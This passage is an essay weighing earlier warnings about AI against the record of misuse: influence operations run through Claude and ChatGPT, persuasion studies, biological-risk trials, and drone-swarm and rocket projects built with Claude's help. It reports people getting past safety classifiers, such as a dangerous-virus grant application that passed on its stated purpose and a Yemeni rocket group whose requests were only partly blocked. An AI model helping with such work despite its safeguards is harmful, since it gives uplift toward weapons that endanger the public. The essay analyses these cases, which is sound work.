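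The NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Spies generally want to stay hidden and criminals want to be paid, so neither has much reason to cause a disaster. The worry is the few people who do want one, because they can now use methods that once took a team.

The lack of novelty is only partly reassuring. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had planted no flaw in the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Four days later, Newsweek reported, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75%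 of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC had forecast that attackers would probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old equipment across such infrastructure. The FBI's warning suggests that some have started trying early, although targeting infrastructure falls far short of disrupting it.

The brothers' warning to Rogan about automated hacking therefore came true fairly quickly. The action plan went further and warned that AI might execute a *catastrophic* cyberattack, which has not happened.

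### Propaganda and persuasion

Mass manipulation requires someone to produce the material, get it in front of people and change their minds. AI has made the material very cheap to produce. It has helped much less with distribution, and most of the evidence on persuasion comes from experiments.

Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. The largest producer of articles was probably a French advertising agency, which set up about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The agency took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Few real people responded. In Bangladesh, one person switched among 29 Claude accounts and used a script to invent news in batches for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Anthropic found matching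 videos on several channels but no sign that they had spread further.

Anthropic rated each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to one community on one platform, to six. The French network got a two, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic got a four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. The operations that reached the most real people generally did so through state media that already had an audience. Anthropic may understate the danger somewhat, since it often catches operations while people are still preparing them, and some of these failed because the company shut them down.

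OpenAI's October 2026 findings were similarly uneven. The company had banned the accounts of Russian operators who ran a sham research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost a hundred articles in about a dozen outlets, but hardly anyone noticed its AI-written comments on social media. Both operations did best when they relied on the credibility of an institution or a publication, a tactic that long predates language models.

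Experiments show that language models can be persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where one did better than the other. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

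*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Using personal details helped only a little. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

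*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments on chatbot persuasion in real elections. About 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris version moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These are large effects for a short conversation, but some of the shift fades, and it doesn't necessarily change how people vote.

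The researchers also paid participants to talk with a chatbot for several minutes, and a fake account on X rarely gets that much of a stranger's attention. A persuasive assistant that people already consult every day would have a far better chance of getting it, so the company that trains the assistant is a more plausible manipulator than a foreign troll farm. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has swung an election this way. The brothers' warning about manipulation has partly held up, because the tools work and propagandists use them, but mass persuasion has not followed.

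### Biological and chemical weapons

The brothers spoke in 2024 of early signs that models could help with biological weapons, but those signs were faint. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using only the internet. Access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant.

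In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. In a small trial, people who used Opus 4 had written plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

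Those safeguards were mainly meant to stop beginners from recreating known weapons. Anthropic now says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give an expert much help with dangerous research, but it can't say the same of its current ones. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions, including many that scientists ask for good reasons.

Sceptics doubt that a model adds much to what textbooks and search engines already provide. They have a point about beginners, because a good plan doesn't give anyone laboratory skills. The research organisation Active Site tested this in 2025 by having 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, so the result doesn't rule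 out a modest benefit. Current models are also considerably stronger than those in the trial.

The evidence about trained scientists is newer and much harder to interpret. Anthropic described five cases of researchers who used Claude for work that could lead to medicines or weapons. One spent several weeks planning bird flu research with it. The classifiers had kept that researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, the newer Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers didn't stop it because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus.

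Anthropic doesn't accuse these scientists of intending harm, and says its cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It suspects that some of the scientists might not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought their research was basic or defensive. If scientists can be mistaken about the purpose of their own work, a classifier is unlikely to identify it from their questions. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

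Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents involved, so nobody outside the company can check its account. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims "that cannot be verified". The public is left relying on a company's judgement in the area where a mistake could be worst. But publishing the missing details might expose innocent scientists and help dangerous ones. A government body with access to the records could check them without publishing anything. Anthropic also offered some evidence against alarm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

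There is even less evidence about chemical weapons. The closest well-known case involved explosives. An American soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. He was the only person who died. OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The case shows that people planning violence will consult a chatbot, but not that ChatGPT made him more dangerous.

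No publicly documented biological or chemical attack has depended on help from an AI model. The brothers' warning remains untested, though the reasons for taking it seriously are stronger than they were in 2024.

### Drones and rockets

The action plan also warned of weapons in which many robots coordinate their movements. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with groups of about three drones. The software let the drones decide among themselves when each would strike. These were real swarms, though small, and an army was using specialised software against military targets.

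In 2026, Anthropic found that a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, had used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A language model on board would choose targets, which could include people, and give the order to detonate with no human involved. The team trained its image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report that the drones had flown in combat. The team said it had funding from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't confirm this.

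A group in northern Yemen got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. It used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Within hours of the test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

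Both groups already had hardware and some expertise, and used the model in place of programmers they would otherwise have needed. AI is evidently making it easier for small teams to try to build weapons that used to require a defence company. The warning about swarms has partly held up, because autonomous swarms exist and amateurs are trying to build them, but nobody has yet used one to cause anything like the damage the action plan described.

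### The comparison with weapons of mass destruction

None of these events resembles the use of a weapon of mass destruction. The AI-assisted attacks described here stole data and money, and the only people reported killed were the man in Las Vegas and those who died in a conventional war. People have done far worse without AI. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the Russian cyberattack NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017.

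The comparison to nuclear weapons also suggests the wrong kind of harm, because the damage from AI so far has been spread over thousands of thefts and frauds, most of them too small to make the news. A nuclear weapon does its damage in one place and all at once, and governments can often tell who used it. Police forces, software companies and IT departments have had more AI misuse to deal with than nonproliferation officials have.

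Harris and colleagues also made a looser comparison, writing that AI might destabilize the world in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". This claim about how states would behave has some support. The United States has used export controls to take a model off the market, and governments now treat the strongest systems as strategic assets. But states can treat a technology as strategically vital even if it can't kill on a nuclear scale.

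Gladstone was mostly warning about systems more capable than those of 2024, so two and a half years without a catastrophe is weak evidence against its warnings. The evidence is weaker still because the companies have kept their most capable models behind the strictest safeguards. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in any of the operations it described. So the record mainly shows what people have done with the second-best models. That will probably change once open models match Mythos at hacking or Fable at biology.
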